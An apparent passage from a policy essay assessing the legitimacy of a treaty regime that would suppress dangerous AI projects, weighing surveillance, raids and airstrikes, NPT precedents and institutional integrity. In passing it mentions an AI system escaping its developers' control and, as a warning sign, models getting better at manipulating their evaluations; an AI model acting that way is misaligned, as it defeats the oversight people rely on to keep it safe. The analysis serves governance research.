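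The ban would also bring surveillance. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the regime would monitor where those researchers worked. The researchers' own governments "may" supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on extinction from AI, would provide for monitoring their whereabouts too. Its ban extends to all AI research outside machine learning, and its article on research has no exemption for applied work.

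The broader the ban, the more people bear these burdens. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They also mention a gentler precedent, a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying displaced AI researchers in the same way would protect their livelihoods and reduce the need to watch them.

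Killing or abducting researchers would plainly violate physical security. Neither draft names this among its Protective Actions, though both lists are open-ended.

Cyber sabotage may do very little harm to anyone but the developer. Ruining a training run wastes money and months of work, but property isn't one of the three rights. Bystanders are in danger when they depend on the same machines, power supply or cooling. Secrecy makes that danger harder to correct, because a hospital harmed by an attack can't complain to an attacker it can't identify. Under the MIRI draft, the attacker's public statement can wait until "security permits". If the founders never acknowledged their attacks, they could repeat the same harm for years without anyone being able to show a pattern.

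Seizing chips at a port endangers few people, but raiding a working data centre puts guards and technicians at risk of injury or death and may also take away computers that other customers need. Article XII of the MIRI draft doesn't provide for returning hardware that a party seized by mistake or for compensating its owner. An accidental death in one raid would be an isolated wrong if the founders then changed how they conducted raids, but keeping chips after learning that a hospital needed them would be a continuing wrong.

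Airstrikes are the most direct threat to physical security, and their effects can spread well beyond the target. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The outages disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). Data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026), and some customers lost their data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

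A day without card payments doesn't violate anyone's right to subsistence, but losing a hospital's records might kill patients. RUSI says armed forces can't reliably tell who is using a large cloud facility, because providers don't publish lists of their clients and the work can move between sites. A regime that bombed AI projects would often face the same problem. By the MIRI draft's figures, about a thousand H100s could reach the draft's training limit in under two weeks, so a forbidden run could easily be in the same building as a bank's servers.

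The draft tells parties to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This lets an attacker put the mission ahead of civilians' lives. After a mistaken strike, the founders could investigate, compensate the victims and change how they choose targets. If they kept a rule under which they could expect to kill bystanders, they would be persisting in a serious injustice, however few strikes they carried out and whether or not the strikes worked.

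### Harm that is only risked

Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of killing civilians and happens to kill nobody. Buchanan and Keohane don't discuss such cases, but their account suggests that the strike could still violate the right to physical security. If rights protect people against threats, then exposing someone to a serious threat removes that protection, even if no harm follows. Twenty such strikes would have a 36% chance of killing nobody, so a regime could persist in endangering people for a long time before anyone died. Not all small risks can count as violations, though, since building a power station also carries some chance of killing a passer-by.

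The same reasoning applies to outside AI projects. A laboratory with a 10% chance of causing human extinction would threaten everyone's physical security, so the regime could say that suppressing it protected the same right that critics accused the regime of violating.

Applying the condition by comparing expected deaths would permit nearly every strike and give bystanders no protection. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of killing 100 people, or five expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the strike would save more lives than it took, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 1.6 billion. Nobody can estimate so small a probability, and the founders could claim a reduction of that size for a strike on almost any large cluster of chips.

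The condition is more useful if it also limits what the regime may do to people who threaten nobody. The founders would then need strong evidence that a particular project was dangerous, and would have to try less harmful ways of stopping it first. The MIRI draft similarly requires credible evidence, but weakens that requirement by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits is aiming at superintelligence. Dozens of models had already exceeded those limits without causing a catastrophe, so doing so is weak evidence of a danger great enough to justify risking civilians' lives.

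Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody knows how much training is too much, so the limits have to be conservative. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a low ceiling, and perhaps to deny chips to anyone who ignores it, but a much weaker reason to bomb them. Someone other than the attacker would also have to check the evidence, a problem Buchanan and Keohane took up in a 2004 proposal on preventive force.

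### Whether the regime must share AI's benefits

Critics might also accuse a regime of injustice for keeping the benefits of AI from poorer countries. Buchanan and Keohane warn against making this accusation hastily. "Duty dumping" is their term for mistakenly assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means to fulfil it and nobody else is doing so. Critics often then wrongly conclude that the institution is illegitimate because it failed in a duty they never showed it had. Duty dumping also distracts people from working out how to divide the burden fairly.

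Buchanan developed the idea with Matthew DeCamp in a chapter on global health, which Voigt (2015) examines in *Responsibility for Global Health*. Their main example is the claim that companies making HIV drugs must supply them affordably to everyone who needs them. They consider this no more plausible than holding grocers responsible for ensuring that nobody goes hungry. Voigt answers that a drug company may be the only one able to help, and may be able to do so cheaply. A grocer who alone could save people's lives at little cost might well have a duty to contribute.

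If Buchanan and DeCamp are right, the founders of a suppression regime don't owe Nigeria medical AI just because they have it and Nigeria needs it. Voigt's reply strengthens the case for such a duty, especially if the regime is a closed pact. Its members alone would have the most advanced systems, and they would have made themselves the only possible suppliers by stopping everyone else from building them.

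Failing to provide a benefit is different from blocking others from producing it. A grocer who doesn't feed a hungry town may have done nothing wrong, but one who burns down a rival's shop has. Buchanan and DeCamp accept a similar distinction. According to Voigt, they think companies have few definite duties to improve global health, but one is not to interfere when states try to promote their citizens' health. A regime that prevented Nigeria from building a system to diagnose malaria would be interfering in this way.

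The regime's founders can answer that nobody is entitled to produce a benefit by endangering everyone else. A town may forbid a grocer to store explosives in the cellar, provided that people can still buy food. Similarly, the founders could forbid dangerous training as long as outsiders could still get the medical and other essential benefits that their own projects would have produced. The founders could supply chips for supervised medical work or give outsiders access to finished systems. The MIRI draft encourages applied research, but it denies non-parties the chips that much of this research needs. In an open coalition, a government could solve the problem by joining, but the patients in its country have no say in that decision.

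A vague promise to share would probably achieve little. Buchanan (2023) argues in *Institutionalizing the Duty to Rescue in a Global Health Emergency* that rich states and drug companies admitted during the Covid-19 pandemic that they ought to help poorer countries, but mostly made meagre and uncoordinated efforts. He proposes an institution that turns loose duties into definite ones. A suppression regime could specify in its treaty which services it would provide, to whom and by when. It would then owe those services because it had promised them, and nobody would need to impose the duty on it.

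### Domination without rights violations

A regime could respect all three rights and still dominate outsiders. Even if it never hurt anyone, left everyone free to choose a job and ensured that no country lacked food or medicine, the United States and China could still decide which AI systems India may build and change the rules whenever they liked. Indians would have good reason to object even though the regime met the condition of minimal moral acceptability.

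Buchanan and Keohane admit this weakness. They write that merely forbidding violations of basic rights is "unresponsive to the familiar complaint" that rich countries unfairly dominate global institutions and take too large a share of the benefits. They decline to add a fairness requirement because people disagree about what fairness is, whether it requires equality (and if so, of welfare, opportunities or resources), and how unfair an institution must be to lose its legitimacy. They leave these questions to the informed argument that the epistemic virtues make possible. In the meantime, respect for basic rights is the minimum requirement, so that voters in powerful democracies can't ignore the worst harms they cause abroad.

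This reply works fairly well for an open coalition. Its members might reasonably disagree about how many votes India should have or how much the founders should pay countries that gave up promising projects, and a standard that settled those questions in advance would lose many people's support. The reply works badly for a closed pact, because the complaint that Buchanan and Keohane consider is mainly about members who receive less than their share, whereas outsiders to a closed pact have no share and cannot challenge the terms. People with very different ideas of fairness could agree that two powers act unfairly when they forbid everyone else to build something while building it themselves. Disagreement about fairness is a good reason to leave difficult cases open, but this case isn't difficult, and minimal moral acceptability still doesn't rule out such a pact.

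## Comparative benefit: better than which alternatives?

A closed pact could respect every basic right and still have trouble meeting the second substantive criterion, comparative benefit. Its founders would justify it as protection against dangerous AI while they continued to build the most powerful AI themselves.

### The condition and its two baselines

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution has a much weaker claim to rule if it can't do the job its founders cite to justify it. A suppression regime would therefore have to make catastrophe less likely. Shutting down many outside AI projects would not meet this requirement if the projects were harmless.

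The benefit must also compare well with what else is possible. A rival arrangement calls an institution's legitimacy into question only if it has four features:

- It provides significantly greater benefits, so a slightly better inspection scheme doesn't discredit the existing one.
- It is feasible, which rules out a world government.
- People can reach it without excessive transition costs, such as months in which the old inspectors have left and the new ones haven't started.
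- It is minimally morally acceptable, so critics can't point to a scheme that works better because it jails researchers without trial.

Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution can damage its legitimacy indirectly by staying ineffective when it could easily improve. This suggests that the people in charge are incompetent or don't care much about the stated goal. If the founders of a closed pact could easily make their own laboratories safer but never did, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the pact was about safety.

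The easier baseline is no institution at all. A regime passes if the world is safer with it than without it. The political theorist Scherz, in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, calls this baseline questionable because the world without the institution may contain wrongs so terrible that almost anything looks good by comparison. The problem is worse when the institution's founders are responsible for many of those wrongs. If most of the danger in an unregulated world came from American and Chinese laboratories, the two governments would be taking credit for slightly reducing a danger that was mostly their own.

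Scherz and Buchanan disagree about the harder baseline, the best feasible institution. Scherz quotes Buchanan's 2013 book as saying that a legitimate institution need not do "a better job than all the other feasible alternative institutions". Scherz objects that judgments of legitimacy are supposed to help people choose between institutions, which they can't do if they leave out a clearly superior one. Leaving it out would also favour the status quo, since an institution that did some good could disregard every proposed improvement.

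Scherz subtracts transition costs from the benefits of any alternative and concludes that only a considerably better one threatens an existing institution. Buchanan and Keohane wrote much the same in 2006. Scherz's main addition is a stricter idea of feasibility. An alternative must be "clearly feasible", meaning that a particular agent would very probably bring it about within a particular period. Without this requirement, people might abandon a mediocre institution for a better one that is never created.

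Whether a better alternative is available depends heavily on who would have to create it. Brazil can't create an open coalition because it can't make the United States halt its laboratories, but the United States and China together probably could. If the main obstacle is that they would rather not limit themselves, they can hardly cite that reluctance as proof that nothing better than a closed pact is available. A president who wanted a coalition but couldn't get it through the legislature would have a better excuse.

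The comparison also depends on when it is made, because what people do now changes what is feasible later. Once a closed pact is running, the difficulty of replacing it counts in its favour, as it could not before any regime existed. The founders could therefore gain an advantage by setting up the pact first and discussing alternatives afterwards.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that with no regime the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 points, 7 from the founders' projects and 3 from outside projects. A closed pact removes 80% of the outside risk and leaves the founders' projects alone. An open coalition removes only 50% of the outside risk, but it also removes 50% of the risk from the founders' projects.

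| Arrangement | Risk from founders | Risk from outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Closed pact | 7 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Open coalition | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The pact is better than having no regime, so it passes on the easier baseline. The coalition is much better than the pact, but only if the founders manage to form it. Suppose a failed attempt leaves no regime, and therefore 10 points of risk. If the chance of success is *p*, trying for the coalition leaves an expected risk of 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 5*p*. That is lower than the pact's 7.6 whenever *p* is above 48%.

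The result depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from outsiders. If the total stays at 10 and outsiders contribute *s* points, the pact leaves 10 − 0.8*s* points, and trying for the coalition is better when *p* exceeds 0.16*s*. If outsiders contribute 1 point instead of 3, the coalition is worth trying when its chance of success is above 16%. If they contribute 7, the pact leaves 4.4 points and is better than the coalition even if the coalition is certain to form.

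Expected value and feasibility can lead to different conclusions. With a 60% chance of success, trying for the coalition leaves an expected 7 points, which is better than the pact's 7.6. But a 60% chance isn't "very probable", so on Scherz's test the coalition doesn't count as an alternative and the pact keeps its standing. Buchanan and Keohane don't attach a probability to "feasible", though they too would presumably want better odds than 60%. An expected-value calculation also leaves out their word "significantly". With a 50% chance of success, trying for the coalition leaves an expected 7.5 points, and an improvement of 0.1 points would hardly discredit an existing institution.

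The stricter test makes sense for outsiders deciding whether to go on respecting an existing pact. If they abandoned it whenever something better had a 60% chance, they would end up with nothing four times in ten. The test makes less sense for founders who haven't signed anything and are still choosing what to attempt. For them, a good chance of a much safer world should count for something even if it falls short of "very probable". If they can still sign the pact after negotiations for the coalition fail, failure leaves 7.6 points instead of 10, and any chance of success makes the coalition worth trying for, apart from the harm from delay.

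Real founders wouldn't have these numbers and might never get them, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen looks the same whether a regime prevented it or it was never going to happen. Researchers who study the spread of nuclear weapons have struggled with this problem for decades.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they received help with peaceful nuclear technology, along with a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970, and about 190 states have signed it.

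The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's record looks good, but the treaty may not be the reason. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Kennedy's forecast may simply have been wrong, though, and countries may have held back for other reasons, such as American promises to defend them.

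A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 6 of 13 quantitative studies found less proliferation among members of the treaty, while 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers are often unsure when a programme began or ended. Because few countries have built the bomb, reclassifying one or two can change a study's result.

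A more basic difficulty is that countries choose whether to join the treaty. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing and gains access to nuclear technology. Another may want the bomb but sign under pressure from its allies, and then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. The treaty restrains only the second country, yet both appear in the data as members without weapons. Researchers can't separate the two by asking governments, because one that wants the bomb has good reason to deny it.

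The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar. According to CSIS, they estimated that non-members had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, against 1.14% for members. If each year were independent, a non-member would have about a 50% chance of doing so over a decade, and a member about 11%.

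This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty worked, though it isn't conclusive. Fuhrmann and Lupu couldn't observe how much each government secretly wanted the bomb, but their checks suggest that these differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

Even if the estimate is right, it compares members with non-members in a world where the treaty exists, whereas judging comparative benefit requires comparing that world with one that has no treaty, or a better one. The treaty may have discouraged non-members too, by making the bomb disreputable, in which case the figures understate its effect. Most states also joined the treaty voluntarily and got something from it, so the figures are much better evidence for an open coalition than for a closed pact.

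### Superpower collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the treaty couldn't have succeeded without the two strongest states coercing others to comply, but that coercion couldn't have worked alone. They built a game-theoretic model of proliferation and compared it with archival evidence and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. If coercion alone had been enough, the treaty would be a more encouraging precedent for a closed pact.

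In Coe and Vaynman's theory, most states complied willingly with the nuclear nonproliferation regime because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. A few states wanted the bomb anyway, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop them. The superpowers could manage this only because there were so few of these states. Each also needed the other's cooperation, to share the burden and to prevent its rival from exploiting its restraint by letting friendly states arm. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

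If that is right, the closed pact in the invented example may be less effective than it looks. Because it would offer outsiders nothing, the founders would have to coerce states that would otherwise have complied willingly. If the pact removed only half of the outside risk, 8.5 points of risk would remain, and a 30% chance of forming the open coalition would be enough to justify trying. The founders could reply that AI chips come from a handful of suppliers, so coercion would be easier than it was with uranium. That may be true as long as the suppliers' governments cooperate, but some of those governments would be outsiders too.

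Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States was the larger cause. He says both superpowers wanted to stabilise the Cold War once each could destroy the other, and that Moscow worried more about West Germany than about China. His account suggests that Washington and Beijing might cooperate on AI only once each feels directly endangered by it, whatever their allies are doing.

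Julia Macdonald asks in the same forum whether a theory built for two superpowers applies to any other period, and whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, suggests that collusion wasn't always necessary. It argues that American non-proliferation policy became stronger after the Cold War because holdouts could no longer play one superpower off against the other. The United States could then entrench a regime that many considered unjust. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, says that competition between the great powers is eroding the cooperation on which non-proliferation depended. An AI pact would need the same rivals to cooperate on a technology in which they are competing even harder.

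The comparison with nuclear weapons is also seriously flawed, because an American warhead in its silo harms nobody unless someone launches it, whereas an AI system that escapes its developers' control could cause a catastrophe nobody intended, whether the developers are American or Nigerian. A closed pact could therefore copy everything that worked in the NPT and still leave most of the danger in place.

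### Bombing Osirak and Iran

Some of a suppression regime's benefit might come from attacks on projects that embargoes failed to stop. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel presented the raid as a success, but *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, disputes this using Iraqi sources and interviews with people from the programme. It found that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction and firm political backing before the raid, and that afterwards Saddam Hussein committed to a much larger secret programme that used different technology. Iraq never built a bomb, but the programme ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

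The raid probably closed off one route to a bomb while increasing Iraq's determination to find another. Whether it caused a net delay depends on what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived, which nobody can know.

The evidence from Iran is more recent and even less settled. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. An early American military intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The strikes may have delayed the program, but they also made the delay harder to measure. War had resumed by March 2026, so researchers may never be able to isolate the effect of the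 2025 strikes.

Assessing comparative benefit also means considering what else might have worked. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier history of Iran's nuclear program. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, UN sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran was still complying at first, according to IAEA reports, but began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened. Critics doubted that inspectors could detect everything. Still, a government that abandons a working agreement has a weak case for claiming later that bombing was the only feasible option.

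MIRI's post on non-members calls Iran and North Korea good historical examples of how to deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is an odd choice, since it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. A single failure of that kind with superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Attackers can also misjudge their targets. The political scientists Bas and Coe model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme with imperfect information and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. Progress and its detection both depend partly on chance, so the state is sometimes surprised by a finished weapon and sometimes starts a "mistaken" preventive war. Mistakes would probably be more common with AI, since researchers can't reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

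Strikes on AI projects might cause longer delays than strikes on centrifuges, which Iran can build for itself. A country under a chip embargo would struggle to replace ten thousand destroyed processors. But its researchers would still have their algorithms and probably a copy of the model, and an attack would give them good reason to move to smaller, better hidden facilities.

### How much risk outsiders add

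The closed pact does best in the invented example when outsiders are very dangerous. Outsiders currently have little of the hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's machines, and new projects in the Gulf and elsewhere may have raised the outside share. If risk were proportional to computing power, outsiders would contribute about 1 point in 10, and a 16% chance of achieving an open coalition would make it worth attempting.

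Risk is probably not proportional to computing power, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The best of these trail the leading closed models by only months, and a project in a country with few chips can start from one and avoid most of the cost of training. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, so a Chinese rule against releasing dangerous models would slow outsiders considerably. If a pact exempted the founders' projects, including what they published, the outsiders it was meant to stop could keep building on that work.

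Outsiders can also make the founders more dangerous, so the risks from the two groups can't just be added together. MIRI's post describes how this could happen to a coalition whose members had halted their own work. If an outside state seemed close to superintelligence and the members weren't sure they could stop it, some might leave the agreement and join the race. Companies in member states might lobby against the halt because less careful foreign competitors were undercutting them. Restraining outsiders would therefore also help keep members committed to the halt.

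This argument supports an open coalition much more than a closed pact, which has no restraint to protect. Scher and colleagues estimate that outsiders would need a couple of years to catch up if the US and China paused. On that estimate, outsiders would become the main danger only after the founders had stopped. If the founders never stop, they will almost certainly build dangerous systems first, and suppressing outsiders will achieve very little.

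### The alternatives in late 2026

A closed pact must also compare well with institutions that already exist or have been proposed. The weakest of these are the UN's. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) recounts the General Assembly's decision to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, but neither body has the power to stop a training run. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference report, from a largely Chinese group of experts, calls for a system centred on the UN and says that export controls haven't effectively restricted the spread of AI. China is the main target of those controls, so the claim is hardly impartial, but the members of a regime that relied on denying chips would need to answer it.

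Many other forums exist. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that there are hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles but no comprehensive global framework. Only a few states consistently take part in the most important initiatives, and their agreements are mostly soft law, which nobody can enforce. These forums could still be useful to a stronger institution. A scientific panel that most countries trusted could tell them whether a limit on training was reasonable, so it is more a possible part of an open coalition than a rival to it.

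A broad treaty with inspections would be a real alternative to the great-power regime. Wasil and colleagues describe two precedents. The chemical weapons treaty has 193 member states, an inspectorate that can visit any of them, and an elected executive council of 41 states. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it until defectors revealed the violations. States can evidently create near-universal institutions with intrusive inspections, and the inspections matter a great deal. But the chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate. If dangerous AI might arrive within five years, the regime's founders could fairly say that a treaty on that schedule isn't feasible in time.

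Domestic regulation already exists, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act. The World Internet Conference argues that national and regional rules cannot easily contain a technology that crosses borders. This is a strong objection to relying on Brazilian or Indian law, but a much weaker one to relying on American and Chinese law, because those two governments have jurisdiction over the companies that create most of the danger. Each could regulate its own companies now without coercing outsiders, but hesitates because the other might not follow.

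This suggests another alternative, in which the two powers restrain their own projects together and leave outsiders alone. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026) suggests in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* how it could work between governments that expect each other to cheat. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their evaluations, or an unusual surge in computing power. When the signs appeared, each side would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the agreement would aim to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the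 better choice.

In the invented example, mutual restraint that halved the founders' risk would leave 3.5 points of risk from the founders and 3 from outsiders. The total of 6.5 is lower than the closed pact's 7.6, and is reached without coercing any outsider. The advantage would disappear if restraint let outsiders catch up and the risk from them rose above 4.1 points. If Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years is right, this could happen fairly soon. Mutual restraint might therefore work best as a first stage that gives the founders time to offer other states terms those states would accept.

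None of these stronger arrangements is clearly feasible in December 2026. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk, but Trump has opposed global rules. The two governments haven't signed a closed pact either. Such a pact might be easier to agree on than a coalition because it would require less of them, but the two rivals would still have to share intelligence and jointly coerce third countries, including some close allies of one or the other. Governments that could do that could probably also accept some limits on their own laboratories. So the founders could defend the pact against the harder baseline only if outsiders were much more dangerous than they now appear, or if a serious attempt at self-restraint had failed.

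An open coalition has a better case than a closed pact because it would reduce the larger source of risk and would have a reason, which the pact lacks, to stop outsiders. It would still have to show that coercing holdouts made people significantly safer than mutual restraint and voluntary membership would. That is easiest to show once most countries have joined and a well-equipped holdout is catching up.

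### Who receives the benefit

The comparative benefit criterion doesn't specify whose benefit counts. Scherz notes that judging an alternative might require looking at how it distributes benefits, but sets that question aside.

In the example, the closed pact reduces everyone's risk by 2.4 points, but people in Lagos lose whatever their own country's projects would have given them, while people in Los Angeles lose almost nothing and gain from the lack of foreign competition. Both groups still face 7 points of risk from the founders' laboratories, but only people in Los Angeles can vote for a government that controls any of those laboratories.

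The founders' motives might not matter if the safety were real. Introducing the 2017 review forum, Maddux quotes a passage on Iran in which the historian Francis Gavin says that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons out of self-interest, and that global security may have been a welcome by-product. Many countries still benefited. But such benefits depend on interests continuing to coincide. A closed pact would protect outsiders from one another for as long as that suited its founders. It would not protect them if the founders decided that a lead over each other was worth a greater risk to everyone.

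## Institutional integrity: whether the regime does what it says

The third substantive criterion, institutional integrity, compares an institution's conduct with its own account of itself. Outsiders can therefore apply it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is or what a fair regime would look like. The comparison is useful because founders who cared more about keeping their lead than about everyone's safety would be unlikely to admit it.

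### Two ways to fail

For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's legitimacy is seriously in doubt if there is a pattern of egregious disparity between what it does and its professed procedures or major goals. One botched inspection wouldn't raise this doubt because it isn't a pattern, nor would a report that comes out a month late, because the lapse isn't egregious.

An institution can also fail because of its design. Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate if its practices or procedures predictably undermine the goals it cites to justify its existence. Their example is the UN Security Council, which now counts stopping large-scale violations of basic rights among its chief goals. If its decision-making leaves it unable to do that, its legitimacy suffers even when every diplomat follows the rules. This test is especially useful for judging a suppression regime because critics can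 apply it to a treaty text before the regime acts.

A failure of integrity suggests that the people in charge are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent and that the institution has no means of correcting this, which makes it unlikely to deliver the goods it promises. Buchanan and Keohane call integrity more forward-looking than comparative benefit. Comparative benefit measures what an institution provides in the current situation, whereas integrity gives people reason to expect that its officials will keep it effective if its goals change. Suppose an AI regime halts all large training runs for ten years and then starts to license some of them. People couldn't tell much from its success in enforcing the halt about whether it would grant licences fairly. They could tell a good deal more from a record of applying its rules equally to friends and rivals, at least until new governments took over.

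### The Oil-for-Food scandal

Buchanan and Keohane's main example is the Oil-for-Food Programme. From 1996 to 2003 the UN let Iraq sell oil despite sanctions, provided that buyers paid into an account the UN controlled and that the money went mainly on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of goods. These figures come from *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

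The UN had let Iraq choose its customers and suppliers, and Iraq used that power to extract bribes. From 2000 it charged oil buyers a secret surcharge, usually 10 to 30 cents a barrel. It also made suppliers pay back about 10% of each contract. Suppliers recovered the money by inflating the prices they charged the UN account. Together with inflated transport fees, these schemes brought Saddam Hussein's government about $1.8 billion.

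The Independent Inquiry Committee linked illicit payments to the contracts of 56% of the oil buyers and 62% of the suppliers. Buchanan and Keohane write that more than half of the companies paid, which is slightly too strong, because the committee warned that an agent or a later purchaser might have made a payment without the company's knowledge.

Buchanan and Keohane think the most damning charge against the UN is that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed its own accountability procedures. Corrupt companies don't by themselves show that the UN lacked integrity. Volcker blamed the Secretariat, the member states and the Council, according to UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005).

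The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) describes what went wrong. A committee of diplomats from the Council's member states supervised the sanctions and decided by consensus. The UN's oil experts told the committee about the surcharges. But when the United States proposed restricting sales to established companies, Russia, which had the most buyers, objected that there was no proof. In 2001 and 2002 UN staff sent the committee at least 70 reports of suspicious prices for goods. Its members seem to have held up only one of those contracts over its price. The surcharges shrank only after the United States and Britain began refusing to approve the oil price until tankers had loaded, which left buyers less profit to cover the surcharges.

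Iraq made far more money, about $8.4 billion, by selling oil outside the programme, mostly to its neighbours. The Security Council knew about these sales. The United States tolerated sales to Jordan and Turkey but not to Syria, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. Syria then joined the Council in 2002 and could block any inquiry into itself.

The investigators found that the programme had nevertheless maintained minimal standards of nutrition and health in Iraq, so an institution can do a lot of good and still lack integrity. The responsible governments knew about the abuses, had the power to act, and mostly didn't. That is stronger evidence against the UN than the $1.8 billion, which a defender could point out was less than 3% of the oil sales.

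The MIRI draft relies on the same consensus rule. If an ally of China built a forbidden cluster, China could stop the Executive Council from acting against it. The draft partly avoids this veto by letting any party take Protective Actions without authorization. But the United States would then decide which of China's allies to pursue, and China would do the same with America's. That design would predictably lead to unequal enforcement, even if both founders sincerely want to prevent superintelligence.

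### How the IMF treated countries with powerful patrons

Buchanan and Keohane also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund enforced its conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. The IMF lends in instalments to governments that promise economic reforms. When a government misses its targets, the payments usually stop automatically. The Executive Board, where the main donor countries have great influence, then decides when to resume them and may soften the conditions. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), Stone therefore measured enforcement by how long each suspension lasted.

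Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to build a statistical model of what makes suspensions longer or shorter. The model included economic conditions, domestic politics, and three signs of a country's ties to the United States, France or Britain: foreign aid, membership in postcolonial organisations, and how similarly it voted in the UN General Assembly.

Suspensions lasted almost 24 months on average for countries at the bottom of the US aid scale, but less than six for a country at the top. That comparison is extreme because the country at the top was Egypt, which received about $2 billion in the early 1990s, when the average was $32 million. A more ordinary difference in aid, one standard deviation, changed the length by between less than one month and 3.5 months. Membership in the CFA Franc Zone, whose currency France guarantees, shortened suspensions by about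 17 months. Commonwealth membership shortened them by about a year, though that estimate ranges from two weeks to two years.

Stone's results count against the idea that countries with patrons fixed their economies sooner. The economic indicators that determine whether a country is complying didn't explain how long its suspension lasted. If members of the two postcolonial organisations had better policies, they should also have stayed in good standing longer than other countries, but they didn't. Countries that received a lot of US aid lost their good standing more often, probably because they had less to fear from breaking their promises.

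Stone blames the donors more than the IMF's staff. Donors want the IMF to be strict in general, but each may prefer to spare an ally in a particular case. Stone's later work, *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, finds that the United States weakens conditions only for important countries vulnerable enough to seek its help, and that the IMF otherwise has broad authority. Ferry and Zeitz also find that borrowers that matter more to the IMF's major shareholders need fewer rounds of negotiation to get a loan.

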